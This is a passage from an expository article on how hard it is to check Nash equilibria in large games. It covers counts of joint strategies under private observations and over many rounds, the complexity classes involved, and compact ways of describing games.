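# Checking a Nash equilibrium in a game with many players: how joint strategies multiply and when deviations are hard to rule out

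## Games, strategies and what it means to check an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy such that no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the idea in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), and it became the standard idea of a stable outcome among people or firms that choose separately. Much of the later interest comes from games with very many players, such as the users of a network, or very many strategies, such as auctions that allow bids on any bundle of goods.

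A choice of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Checking this is a separate computational task from finding an equilibrium. Its difficulty depends on how many such changes there are and how much work it takes to compute the payoff from each.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A finite game, as Etessami (2026) defines it in *Mixed Strategies, Expected Payoffs, and Nash Equilibrium*, has n players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan without randomness: it fixes one action for everything the player might observe before acting. In the simplest games players observe nothing, so a pure strategy is just an action, and the examples below are all of this kind. (Where players do observe something first, the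 number of plans grows very fast.)

A profile, or joint strategy, is one strategy for each player. A pure profile, written s = (s₁, …, sₙ), contains only pure strategies, and uᵢ(s) is player i's payoff at s. The payoff table, or normal form, lists every player's payoff at every pure profile.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy xᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's pure strategies, and each player draws from it independently of the others. Player i's expected payoff is then an average over all pure profiles, each weighted by the probability that it comes up. Serna (2026), in *Mixed strategies and Nash Equilibria*, writes it as

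uᵢ(x) = Σₛ x₁(s₁) · x₂(s₂) · … · xₙ(sₙ) · uᵢ(s),

where the sum runs over every pure profile s. The product of probabilities is where independence enters.

A deviation is a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. Write x₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for the profile after player i has switched to yᵢ. A best response is a strategy that gives player i the highest expected payoff against x₋ᵢ. A profile x is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy in it is a best response to the rest, that is, if

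uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every player i and every strategy yᵢ.

An ε-equilibrium relaxes this by letting each player gain at most ε by deviating alone, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The relaxation is sometimes needed because not every equilibrium can be written exactly in fractions. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash solved a simplified three-player poker game and found a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with an irrational probability, (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have at least one equilibrium in fractions, but some games with three or more players have none. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2009), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, therefore allow a small error when they study mixed profiles of such games.

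### A check by hand

In an example game with three players, player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses l or r. There are eight pure profiles with three payoffs each, or 24 payoffs in total. The table below lists them, along with what each player would gain or lose by switching actions while the other two keep theirs.

| Profile | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 | Player 1 switches | Player 2 switches | Player 3 switches | Equilibrium? |
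|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLl | 4, 6, 2 | +4 | −5 | +3 | no |
| TLr | 5, 5, 5 | +2 | −1 | −3 | no |
| TRl | 8, 1, 7 | +1 | +5 | +2 | no |
| TRr | 1, 4, 9 | −1 | +1 | −2 | no |
| BLl | 8, 6, 6 | −4 | 0 | +1 | no |
| BLr | 7, 4, 7 | −2 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| BRl | 9, 6, 5 | −1 | 0 | −5 | yes |
| BRr | 0, 3, 0 | +1 | +1 | +5 | no |

Suppose the claimed equilibrium is BLr. Player 1 gets 7 and would get 5 at TLr. Player 2 gets 4 and would get 3 at BRr. Player 3 gets 7 and would get 6 at BLl. Nobody gains by deviating, so the claim is true. The check uses six of the 24 payoffs. BRl is also an equilibrium. Player 2 would get the same payoff by deviating from it, but the definition only forbids strict gains.

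BLl is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 3 would get 7 instead of 6 by switching from l to r. One profitable deviation is enough to refute the claim, so the other two players' comparisons aren't needed to reject it. Payoffs in this game run from 0 to 9, so dividing by 9 puts them on the standard scale from 0 to 1, and player 3's gain of 1 becomes 1/9. BLl is an ε-equilibrium for every ε of at least 1/9, or about 0.11.

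Checking a mixed profile takes a little more arithmetic. If all three players choose their strategies by tossing fair coins, each pure profile has probability 1/8, and player 1's expected payoff is 42/8 = 5.25. While the other two keep tossing coins, player 1's expected payoff is 4.5 from always playing T and 6 from always playing B. Player 1 therefore gains 0.75 by switching to B, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

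Now let player 1 play B and player 3 play l, while player 2 tosses a coin between L and R. Player 1 gets 8.5 on average and would get 6 from T. Player 2 gets 6 from either action. Player 3 gets 5.5 and would get 3.5 from r. This is an equilibrium, even though half the time it produces BLl, which is not an equilibrium as a pure profile. Player 3 would do better with r if player 2 plays L, but would get 0 from r if player 2 plays R, and has to choose before knowing how the coin lands. If player 2 plays L with probability q, player 3 gets an average of 5 + q from l and 7q from r, so the profile remains an equilibrium as long as q is at most 5/6. This small game therefore has infinitely many equilibria, and verifying one of them gives no information about the rest.

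### Why only pure deviations need checking

The definition of equilibrium requires a comparison with every strategy yᵢ, including the infinitely many mixed ones. The checks above compared each profile only with pure alternatives, which a short argument justifies.

Fix what the other players do. If player i uses the mixture yᵢ, the expected payoff is

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = Σₐ yᵢ(a) · uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ),

where a runs over player i's pure strategies. To get this from the earlier formula, collect all the terms in which player i plays a and take out the common factor yᵢ(a). The weights yᵢ(a) are non-negative and add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the payoffs that the pure strategies earn. An average cannot exceed its largest entry. If some mixture pays player i more than uᵢ(x), at least one pure strategy in that mixture pays more than uᵢ(x) too. So whenever a profitable deviation exists,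 a profitable pure deviation exists, and the best pure deviation gains as much as the best deviation of any kind. The same reasoning holds for an ε-equilibrium with uᵢ(x) + ε in place of uᵢ(x).

In the game of three coins, if player 1 plays T with probability t, the expected payoff is 4.5t + 6(1 − t) = 6 − 1.5t. The graph of this payoff is a straight line, so over an interval it is highest at one of the ends.

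Nash stated the resulting criterion in 1951 and called it "trivial". Under a second test he derived from it, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability is a best response. In the mixed equilibrium above, L and R must therefore both give player 2 the maximum expected payoff, and both give 6. A checker can reject a profile at once if any player uses two actions with different expected payoffs.

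The argument relies on expected payoff being linear in one player's own probabilities. It gives no such shortcut when several players change strategy at once, because the formula then multiplies their probabilities together. Nash called such functions "polylinear", meaning linear in each player's probabilities separately. The argument also assumes that players care about expected payoff. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, player 2 wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. A player who judged strategies by the worst expected payoff an opponent could inflict would rate each pure action at 0 and a fair coin at 1/2, and so would prefer mixing to either pure action.

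### Many profiles, few deviations

A game with n players and m actions each has mⁿ pure profiles, since each player's m choices combine with everyone else's. From any one profile, each player can switch to m − 1 other actions, so there are n(m − 1) pure single-player deviations. The three-player game has 8 profiles and 3 deviations from each. With 20 players and 10 actions each, there are 10²⁰ profiles and 180 deviations from each. With 100 players and two actions each, there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ profiles and 100 deviations from each.

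The payoff table for n players with m actions each has n · mⁿ entries, but checking a pure profile requires reading only m entries per player. In the 100-player game with two actions each, that means 200 entries out of roughly 1.27 × 10³². Checking an equilibrium is easy in many very large games, but in others it can provably be as hard as some of the hardest problems that computer scientists study.

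Both facts can hold because the count assumes that m is small and ignores how much work each comparison takes. A player who acts on private information can have an enormous number of pure strategies, each of them a possible deviation. In a pure profile, a comparison needs two payoffs. When players randomise, it needs two expected payoffs, each a sum with up to mⁿ terms. Only n(m − 1) probabilities are needed to describe a mixed profile, but the profile can spread probability over all mⁿ outcomes. The lemma about pure deviations reduces the number of comparisons from infinite to n(m − 1), but it doesn't reduce the computation each one requires.

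### Checking, finding and deciding existence

Three tasks are easy to confuse. Checking means deciding whether a given profile is an equilibrium of a given game. Finding means producing an equilibrium given only the game. Deciding existence means determining, again from the game alone, whether it has an equilibrium of some stated kind. Schoenebeck and Vadhan call these tasks IsNash, FindNash and ExistsPureNash, and one can be much harder than another for the same game.

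The existence problem needs the words "of some stated kind" because Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His 1951 proof uses the same quantities as an equilibrium check, namely each player's gain from switching to each pure strategy, counted as zero if switching would not help. The proof adjusts a profile by adding each gain to the probability of the corresponding pure strategy, then rescaling so that each player's probabilities add up to 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. In that profile, every player uses at least one pure strategy that pays no more than the player's current average. That strategy has zero gain, so the rescaling would shrink its probability if any of the player's other gains were positive. Since the probabilities do not change, every gain is zero and the profile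 is an equilibrium. The proof does not give an efficient way to find such a profile.

A game need not have a pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, whoever loses at a pure profile gains 1 by switching, so none of the four pure profiles is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players toss fair coins. Schoenebeck and Vadhan note that in any ε-equilibrium of this game, each player's probability of heads is within 2ε of one half. Another nontrivial existence problem is whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a stated payoff. In the three-player game, BRl is an equilibrium that gives everyone at least 5, with payoffs 9, 6 and 5. BLr does not meet this requirement because player 2 gets only 4.

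When checking allows a tolerance ε, Schoenebeck and Vadhan require a correct procedure to accept every exact equilibrium and reject every profile that is not even an ε-equilibrium. It may accept or reject profiles in between. Acceptance therefore proves that no player can gain more than ε by deviating, but some player may still be able to gain a smaller amount.

### Complexity classes in plain words

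Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth, as in 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can verify in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone given 300 names can confirm that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

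A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems that are equivalent in this way. Whether P equals NP is still open as of December 2026, though most computer scientists believe the two differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). An NP-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. This limit applies to the worst inputs, and as Fortnow points out, software can still work well on the cases people care about.

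The class coNP is defined like NP, except that the "no" answers have the short proofs. The problem of checking an equilibrium is in coNP whenever payoffs are quick to compute, because naming one player and one better strategy proves that a profile is not an equilibrium, as with player 3 and r at BLl. Proving that a profile is an equilibrium requires ruling out every deviation, and if there are exponentially many, there may be no short way to do so. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as any problem in coNP.

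One step up is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose problems combine two quantifiers. They ask whether something exists such that, for every choice of something else, a quickly checkable condition holds. Whether a game has a pure equilibrium is a question of this form, because a pure equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain by any deviation.

#P is a class of counting problems, such as how many inputs make a given circuit output 1. Counting comes into equilibrium checking through expected payoffs. If every player tosses a fair coin and player 1's payoff is always 0 or 1, the expected payoff is the number of profiles that pay 1, divided by 2ⁿ. Exact counting is at least as hard as everything in the polynomial hierarchy, by a theorem of Toda that Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts, and it remains unknown whether polynomial time suffices for it.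 The result in that post's title, which Anthropic proved in November 2026, separates algebraic counterparts of P and NP. It does not settle P versus NP.

Randomized algorithms are a weaker tool but often sufficient. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm using random bits can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), that chance is at most 2⁻ᵏ for an input of length k. Estimating an expected payoff from random samples is a computation of this type. Another class, PPAD, captures the task of finding approximate Nash equilibria and consists of search problems that always have a solution.

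All these classes measure work against the length of the input, which for a game is its description. Suppose the input for the 100-player game is the full payoff table. A program that tests every pure profile for profitable deviations runs in polynomial time, because the table is already longer than the list of profiles. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is therefore in P for games in table form, but this doesn't help with the 100-player game because no computer could store its table. If a page of rules generates the same payoffs, the same program takes time exponential in the length of the page. For this reason, Schoenebeck and Vadhan study many-player games through concise descriptions, and a hardness result about equilibria has a definite meaning only when it is clear how the game is described.

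## Counting the pure joint strategies

Players can have different numbers of pure strategies. If player i has |Sᵢ| of them, the game has |S₁| · |S₂| · … · |Sₙ| pure profiles, and its payoff table contains n · |S₁| · … · |Sₙ| numbers, the count that Schoenebeck and Vadhan use. Working out |Sᵢ| is harder, because private observations and time can make it enormous.

### Players who observe nothing

If all n players have m actions and observe nothing before acting, these counts are mⁿ and n · mⁿ, as before. With two actions each, the numbers are:

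| Players | Pure profiles, 2ⁿ | Payoff entries, n · 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 1.27 × 10³² |
| 300 | 2.04 × 10⁹⁰ | 6.11 × 10⁹² |

If each player has two pure strategies, each extra player slightly more than doubles the size of the payoff table. At one byte per payoff, the table takes 21 megabytes for 20 players and 44 terabytes for 40. With 300 players, there are more pure profiles than atoms in the observable universe, commonly estimated at about 10⁸⁰.

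Adding players increases the number of profiles more than adding actions does. If 100 players have two actions each, giving each player a third action raises the number of profiles to 5.15 × 10⁴⁷, while adding another 100 players with two actions each raises it to 1.61 × 10⁶⁰.

### Private observations

In some games, each player learns something privately before acting, such as which card they hold or how much they value an item at auction. A pure strategy then specifies an action for each possible observation, so a player with m actions and k possible observations has mᵏ pure strategies. For example, a player who may hold card 1, 2 or 3 and can either pass or bet has 2³ = 8 pure strategies, including odd ones such as betting only when holding card 2.

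The same count applies to a single decision maker who sees which of |S| states the world is in and then picks one of |A| actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the number of policies in this case as |A|^|S|.

If each of n players has m actions and k possible observations, there are (mᵏ)ⁿ = mⁿᵏ pure profiles. If the players have different numbers of possible observations, the exponent is the sum of those numbers. A bidder with ten possible valuations and ten permitted bids has 10¹⁰ pure strategies, so two such bidders have 10²⁰ pure profiles, as many as 20 players with ten actions each and nothing to observe. Real card games have far more. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* gives the number of five-card hands as 2,598,960. A player who sees such a hand and chooses once between passing and betting has 2 to the power 2,598,960 pure strategies,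 a number about 782,000 digits long.

The number of pure profiles depends only on the product nk, so games with very different n and k can have the same number. The number of pure deviations from one profile depends on n and k separately, because each of the n players can switch to mᵏ − 1 other pure strategies, which gives n(mᵏ − 1) deviations. All three games below have two actions per player and 2¹⁰⁰ pure profiles.

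| Game | Pure strategies per player | Pure deviations from one profile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 players, nothing to observe | 2 | 100 |
| 10 players, 10 possible observations each | 1,024 | 10,230 |
| 2 players, 50 possible observations each | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |

In the first game, a person can check a claimed pure equilibrium by hand in an afternoon by trying every deviation. In the third game, a computer testing a million deviations a second would need about 71 years.

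### Why a plan covers observations that never occur

The count includes instructions for situations that don't arise when everyone follows the profile, because these instructions can decide whether the profile is an equilibrium.

Suppose a newcomer chooses whether to enter a market, and an established firm sees the choice. If the newcomer enters, the established firm either starts a price war or shares the market. Staying out gives the newcomer 1 and the established firm 3. A price war gives each firm 0, and sharing gives each firm 2.

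If the newcomer stays out and the established firm plans a price war in case of entry, the profile is an equilibrium because neither can gain by deviating. The newcomer would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the established firm gets 3 whatever it plans. If the established firm plans to share instead, the newcomer still stays out and the payoffs are the same, but the newcomer could now get 2 by entering, so the profile is not an equilibrium. A checker who knew only what the two firms actually do couldn't tell these profiles apart.

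In general, a deviation by one player can produce observations that another player would otherwise never receive, and the payoff from the deviation depends on how that other player responds. The response may even be bad for the player who makes it. Once the newcomer has entered, for example, a price war gives the established firm 2 less than sharing would. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) uses the game theorists' term "incredible threat" for a bad response at a point that play doesn't reach. The definition of a Nash equilibrium permits such threats, so a checker has to accept the first profile.

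A player's plan can safely leave out any observation that the rules make impossible no matter what anyone does, and any point that the player's own earlier move rules out.

### Decisions over several rounds

The standard formula for counting pure joint strategies in games played over several rounds comes from research on decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes. These model a team, such as a group of robots, whose actions change the state of the world. Each member sees only its own partial and possibly noisy observations, and all members share one reward. If the members have separate rewards, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. The formula is the same for both because the number of strategies doesn't depend on the rewards.

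Let each player choose an action in each of T rounds, receive one of o possible observations after each round and remember all of them. In round 1 there is nothing to remember, so there is one decision point. In round 2 there are o, one for each observation the player may have received. In round 3 there are o², one for each sequence of two observations, and in round T there are oᵀ⁻¹. Let D be the total:

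D = 1 + o + o² + … + oᵀ⁻¹.

Multiplying by o gives a sum with almost the same terms. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves oD − D = oᵀ − 1, so

D = (oᵀ − 1)/(o − 1).

A pure strategy picks one of m actions at each of these D points. Each player therefore has mᴰ pure strategies, and n players have mⁿᴰ pure profiles. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) uses the same formula. Because the exponent grows exponentially with the number of rounds T, the number of profiles grows doubly exponentially with T.

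*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) derives the same result by drawing each plan as a tree. Each node has an action and one branch for each possible observation. With two observations and three rounds, the tree has seven nodes. The player starts at the root and follows the branches that match what they observe, so they use only three of the seven nodes each time they play.

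For two players with two actions and two observations, the counts are:

| Rounds T | Decision points per player | Pure strategies per player | Pure profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2² = 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 2⁶ = 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 2⁶² ≈ 4.61 × 10¹⁸ |

Each row of the table also follows from the previous one. A plan for T + 1 rounds consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining T rounds. If there are N plans for T rounds, there are m · Nᵒ plans for T + 1 rounds. With two actions and two observations, each further round squares the number of plans and then doubles it.

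Bernstein and colleagues built plans in this way for a game with these numbers. Two transmitters share a channel, and each one sends a message or waits in each round. If both send, the messages collide. Each then receives a noisy signal of whether a message got through. A program that kept every plan completed three rounds before running out of memory on a computer with 2 gigabytes.

The likely reason, given the counts in the table, is that the program stores a value for every pair of plans in each of the game's five states. That comes to 5 × 16,384 = 81,920 values for three rounds and about 5.4 billion for four. A second program, which discarded plans as soon as others did at least as well in every case, completed the fourth round with about 1% of the plans but couldn't complete a fifth.

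The number of pure profiles grows much faster in problems with slightly more actions and observations. In one standard test problem, two robots push boxes around a grid, and each robot has four actions and five possible observations. For two rounds there are 4¹², or about 17 million, pure profiles. For four rounds the number has 188 digits, and for six rounds it has 4,704 digits.

Long games also make a single strategy hard to write down. Over 20 rounds with two possible observations per round, one strategy has 1,048,575 entries. A claimed equilibrium of such a game is either a very long list or a short rule that generates the actions, and the difference matters when the computation needed for a check is measured relative to the length of its input.

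The formula assumes that every observation can follow every action and that players have perfect memory. If some observations can't follow some actions, D is only an upper bound. A player who remembers only the round number and the latest observation has 1 + o(T − 1) decision points, or 39 over 20 rounds with two observations, so the number of strategies is singly exponential in T. A checker needs to know whether the rules of the game limit memory or the claimed strategies just don't depend on the full history, because in the second case a deviating player may still use it.

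The denominator is zero when o = 1, so this case needs separate treatment. A player then learns nothing between rounds and has T decision points and mᵀ pure strategies.

### Full and reduced plans in Kuhn poker

Kuhn designed a version of poker simple enough to solve completely, and it shows how the count depends on what a plan has to include. Two players put in one unit each and draw one card each from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3. Player 1 passes or bets one unit, and then player 2 has the same choice. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 gets a second turn to pass or bet. After two passes or two bets in a row, the higher card wins. A player who passes after a bet gives up the hand and loses their first unit. Each of the six possible deals can be played in five ways, so there are only 30 possible plays.

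Player 2 has six decision points, since they can hold any of three cards and face either a pass or a bet from player 1. A pure strategy picks one of two actions at each point, so player 2 has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Player 1 also has six decision points, one on the first turn and one on the second for each card, and so also has 64 pure strategies.

For player 1, however, many of these plans are duplicates. A player who bets on the first turn never gets a second, so an instruction for that second turn has no effect. Player 1 therefore has three distinct options for each card: bet at once, pass and then pass again if player 2 bets, or pass and then bet if player 2 bets. That leaves 3³ = 27 plans, the number Kuhn gives. Player 2's 64 plans can't be reduced this way, because player 1's move determines whether player 2 faces a pass or a bet. The game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pure profiles with full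 plans, and 27 × 64 = 1,728 without the duplicates.

A reduced strategy is a plan that omits decision points ruled out by the player's own earlier moves. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) defines two strategies of a player as behaviourally equivalent if they leave the same decision points of that player reachable and choose the same actions there. Each reduced strategy represents a group of equivalent full strategies. Since equivalent strategies earn the same payoff against anything the others do, a checker who tests one from each group misses no profitable deviation. In Kuhn's game, this leaves 89 deviations to check from a pure profile instead of 126.

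The formula for T rounds counts reduced plans, which have one instruction for each sequence of observations the player could have received so far. These plans leave out the player's own past actions because a player who follows a pure strategy can work those out. A full plan has a separate instruction for every sequence of actions and observations. There are (mo)ᵗ⁻¹ such sequences at round t, so it covers ((mo)ᵀ − 1)/(mo − 1) decision points. With two actions, two observations and three rounds, that is 21 points instead of 7, and each player has 2,097,152 full plans instead of 128 reduced ones.

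The number of full plans can also depend on how the game tree is drawn. A player who chooses between a, b and c has three strategies. If the tree splits that choice into two steps, first a or "not a" and then b or c, the player has four full plans, two of which lead to a, but still three reduced plans. Battigalli and colleagues prove that two game trees have the same reduced strategies leading to the same outcomes, apart from labels, exactly when a series of changes turns one into the other. Each change either swaps the order of simultaneous moves or, as in this example, merges or splits consecutive decisions by one player.

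This matters when someone describes a profile loosely. If player 1 in Kuhn poker "picks a strategy at random", the probability of an opening bet on any given card is 1/2 with the full list and 1/3 with the reduced one. These are different mixed strategies, so a checker has to ask which is meant.

Game theory includes the extra instructions in a strategy even though they never affect play. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual reading of a strategy as a plan of action doesn't fit the way theorists use the concept. In his view, an equilibrium strategy also describes the considerations that make the plan optimal. On that reading, an instruction for a point that player 1 has already ruled out can be useful because it states what would have happened there. The instruction makes no difference when checking the Nash condition alone.

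Kuhn shortens the lists further by discarding strategies when another does at least as well. For example, a player facing a bet should never bet on a 1 or pass with a 3. Removing these strategies makes others unnecessary, and Kuhn ends up with eight for player 1 and four for player 2, or 32 profiles instead of the original 4,096.

This kind of shortening is less safe than merging duplicates. A claimed equilibrium might use one of the discarded strategies, and Kuhn has to argue separately that no optimal strategy in this game does. The later steps also assume that the opponent no longer uses the strategies discarded earlier. One of these steps removes opening bets on a 2, but such a bet earns more than an opening pass against an opponent who passes with a 3 when facing a bet.

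### Which source of growth dominates

The counts above all have the form mⁿᴰ, where D is the number of decision points per player. D is 1 if players observe nothing, k if each receives one of k observations before a single action, and (oᵀ − 1)/(o − 1) over T rounds. For fixed n and D, the count grows only polynomially with the number of actions. It grows exponentially with the number of players or of possible observations before a single action, and doubly exponentially with the number of rounds if o is at least 2.

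The next table starts from two players, two actions, two observations and three rounds, and doubles one quantity at a time.

| Change | Pure profiles | Pure deviations from one profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 | 254 |
| Four players | 2²⁸ ≈ 2.68 × 10⁸ | 508 |
| Four actions | 2²⁸ ≈ 2.68 × 10⁸ | 32,766 |
| Four observations | 2⁴² ≈ 4.40 × 10¹² | 4,194,302 |
| Six rounds | 2¹²⁶ ≈ 8.51 × 10³⁷ | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ |

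Doubling the players gives the same number of profiles here as doubling the actions only because the game starts with two actions. A second doubling gives 2⁵⁶ profiles with eight players but 2⁴² with eight actions.

In a game with a single round, the number of players and the number of possible observations affect the number of profiles in the same way. Adding a player multiplies the number of profiles by mᵏ, and adding a possible observation for every player multiplies it by mⁿ. Adding a player therefore increases the number more than adding an observation when k is larger than n, and less when k is smaller.

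With at least two possible observations, one more round always multiplies the count by more than one more player does. An extra round gives every existing player oᵀ new decision points, while an extra player adds only (oᵀ − 1)/(o − 1) in total, which is less than oᵀ. The number of players dominates the count only in short games where players observe little. Two players with two actions and two observations have 2⁵¹⁰ pure profiles after eight rounds, while 300 players with two actions who act once and observe nothing have 2³⁰⁰.

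The column of deviations matters more for checking. The number of deviations, n(mᴰ − 1), grows linearly with the number of players, although it would grow exponentially if groups could change strategy together. More observations or rounds increase D, which multiplies both the deviations and the profiles. A large number of deviations doesn't by itself prove that a check is hard, because a player can often work out a best response one observation at a time. For example, the single decision maker has |A|^|S| policies, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding the best one takes only polynomial time when the state is visible.

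These formulas treat the players as distinct. If the players are interchangeable, only the number following each strategy matters. Karabulut and Braun consider 12 agents with two actions, two observations and two rounds. Each agent has eight policies, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, pure profiles, but only 50,388 distinct ones if the agents are interchangeable.

An earlier approach that Karabulut and Braun criticise counted actions and observations instead. A plan for the group then sets how many members should take each action, based on how many made each observation. Both numbers can take 13 values, so a two-round plan has 14 decision points with 13 options at each, which gives 13¹⁴, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁵, plans. The description of the game is shorter than before, but the number of joint plans is more than 50,000 times larger.

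## Describing a large game without listing every joint strategy

If 100 players have two actions each, a program reading a billion payoffs a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to read the full payoff table once. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) say in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* that many problems about large games count as easy "for the wrong reason", because their input is so long.

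Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is in P for games given as payoff tables but NP-complete for compact descriptions, according to a summary by Jiang and Leyton-Brown in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. Complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, and compact descriptions are shorter, so the games themselves are no harder to analyse.

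A good description of the 100-player game lets an algorithm compute the 200 payoffs needed to check a pure profile. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden define a succinct game by two polynomial-time algorithms that work from the description. One returns the number of players and the number of strategies each player has, and the other returns any player's payoff at any pure profile. A short description isn't enough because, as Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat point out in *Action-Graph Games* (2011), one could assign short ID numbers to all the games of interest, but an ID number doesn't help an algorithm compute anything about the game.

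### Limiting who affects whom

In a graphical game, which Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) introduced in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, each player is a point in a network, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. A player with d neighbours and m actions needs a table of mᵈ⁺¹ payoffs, so n such players need n · mᵈ⁺¹. With 100 players, two actions and three neighbours each, that is 16 payoffs per player and 1,600 in total. (Kearns and colleagues count players among their own neighbours, so they would say four.)

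Their examples include salespeople who compete with those in adjacent regions and computers that share work with the machines they are connected to. Distant players can still affect each other indirectly, because one player's change may lead neighbours to change, and then their neighbours.

One player who influences many others can make the description very large if the links run both ways. A broadcaster who affects all 99 others then has 99 neighbours and a table of 2¹⁰⁰ payoffs. Schoenebeck and Vadhan use one-way links, which count only the influences on a player. The broadcaster therefore adds at most one neighbour to each other player, whose table grows from 16 payoffs to at most 32. A player whose payoff depends on everyone still needs a table of 2¹⁰⁰ payoffs.

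In a polymatrix game, every player can affect every other player, but only in pairs. Each player plays a two-player game against every other player, has to use the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. With 100 players there are 4,950 pairs, and with two actions per player each pair needs eight payoffs, for a total of 39,600. In general, a game with n players and m actions per player needs n(n − 1)m² payoffs.

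Polymatrix games can't represent some simple situations because they add up payoffs from two-player games. Suppose a player earns 1 if two colleagues both help and 0 otherwise, whatever the player does. In a polymatrix game, the payoff when both help plus the payoff when neither helps must equal the sum of the two payoffs when exactly one helps, because both totals include each colleague's contribution from helping once and from not helping once. In this example, the first total is 1 and the second is 0. Hypergraphical games avoid the problem by adding up payoffs from games among larger groups, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use them as a common generalisation of graphical and polymatrix games.

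The same pairwise payoffs can also describe a game in which each player receives the largest of them instead of the sum. This makes expected payoffs harder to compute, though *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Counting players instead of naming them

In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions and payoff function, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action. With 100 players and three actions, the 99 others can divide among the actions in 5,050 ways. Listing a payoff for each of these ways and each of the player's own three actions takes 15,150 numbers, compared with 5.15 × 10⁴⁹ in the full payoff table. With n players and m actions, the list has m · C(n + m − 2, m − 1) numbers, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

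This works well only when there are few actions. With ten actions, the 100-player game needs about 3.9 × 10¹³ numbers.

In an anonymous game, as in a symmetric one, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action, but each player can have a different payoff function. Commuters, for example, may all care how crowded each route is but live in different places. Describing an anonymous game with n players takes n times as many numbers as describing a symmetric one, or 1,515,000 for 100 players and three actions.

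Congestion games, which Rosenthal introduced in 1973, model players who share facilities such as roads. An action is a set of facilities, and each facility has a delay that depends only on how many players use it. Each player tries to minimize the total delay of the facilities they choose. With n players, the description needs n delays per facility, plus a list of each player's actions. These games always have a pure equilibrium, as Jiang and colleagues note, so they can't represent games without one, such as matching pennies.

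The list of actions can be much longer than the list of delays. A street grid of 20 by 20 blocks has 840 street segments, so describing the game for 100 drivers takes 84,000 delays. A driver crossing from one corner to the opposite one has about 138 billion shortest routes. That is too many deviations to try one by one, even for one driver, but an ordinary route-finding algorithm can find the fastest route from the map and delays without listing them all.

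Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call a succinct game *polynomial type* if the numbers of players and of strategies per player are at most polynomial in the length of the game's description. The number of pure deviations from a profile is then polynomial too. The distinction also matters for correlated equilibria, in which players may follow coordinated recommendations. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) resolves several long-standing questions about games beyond polynomial type.

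### Networks of actions

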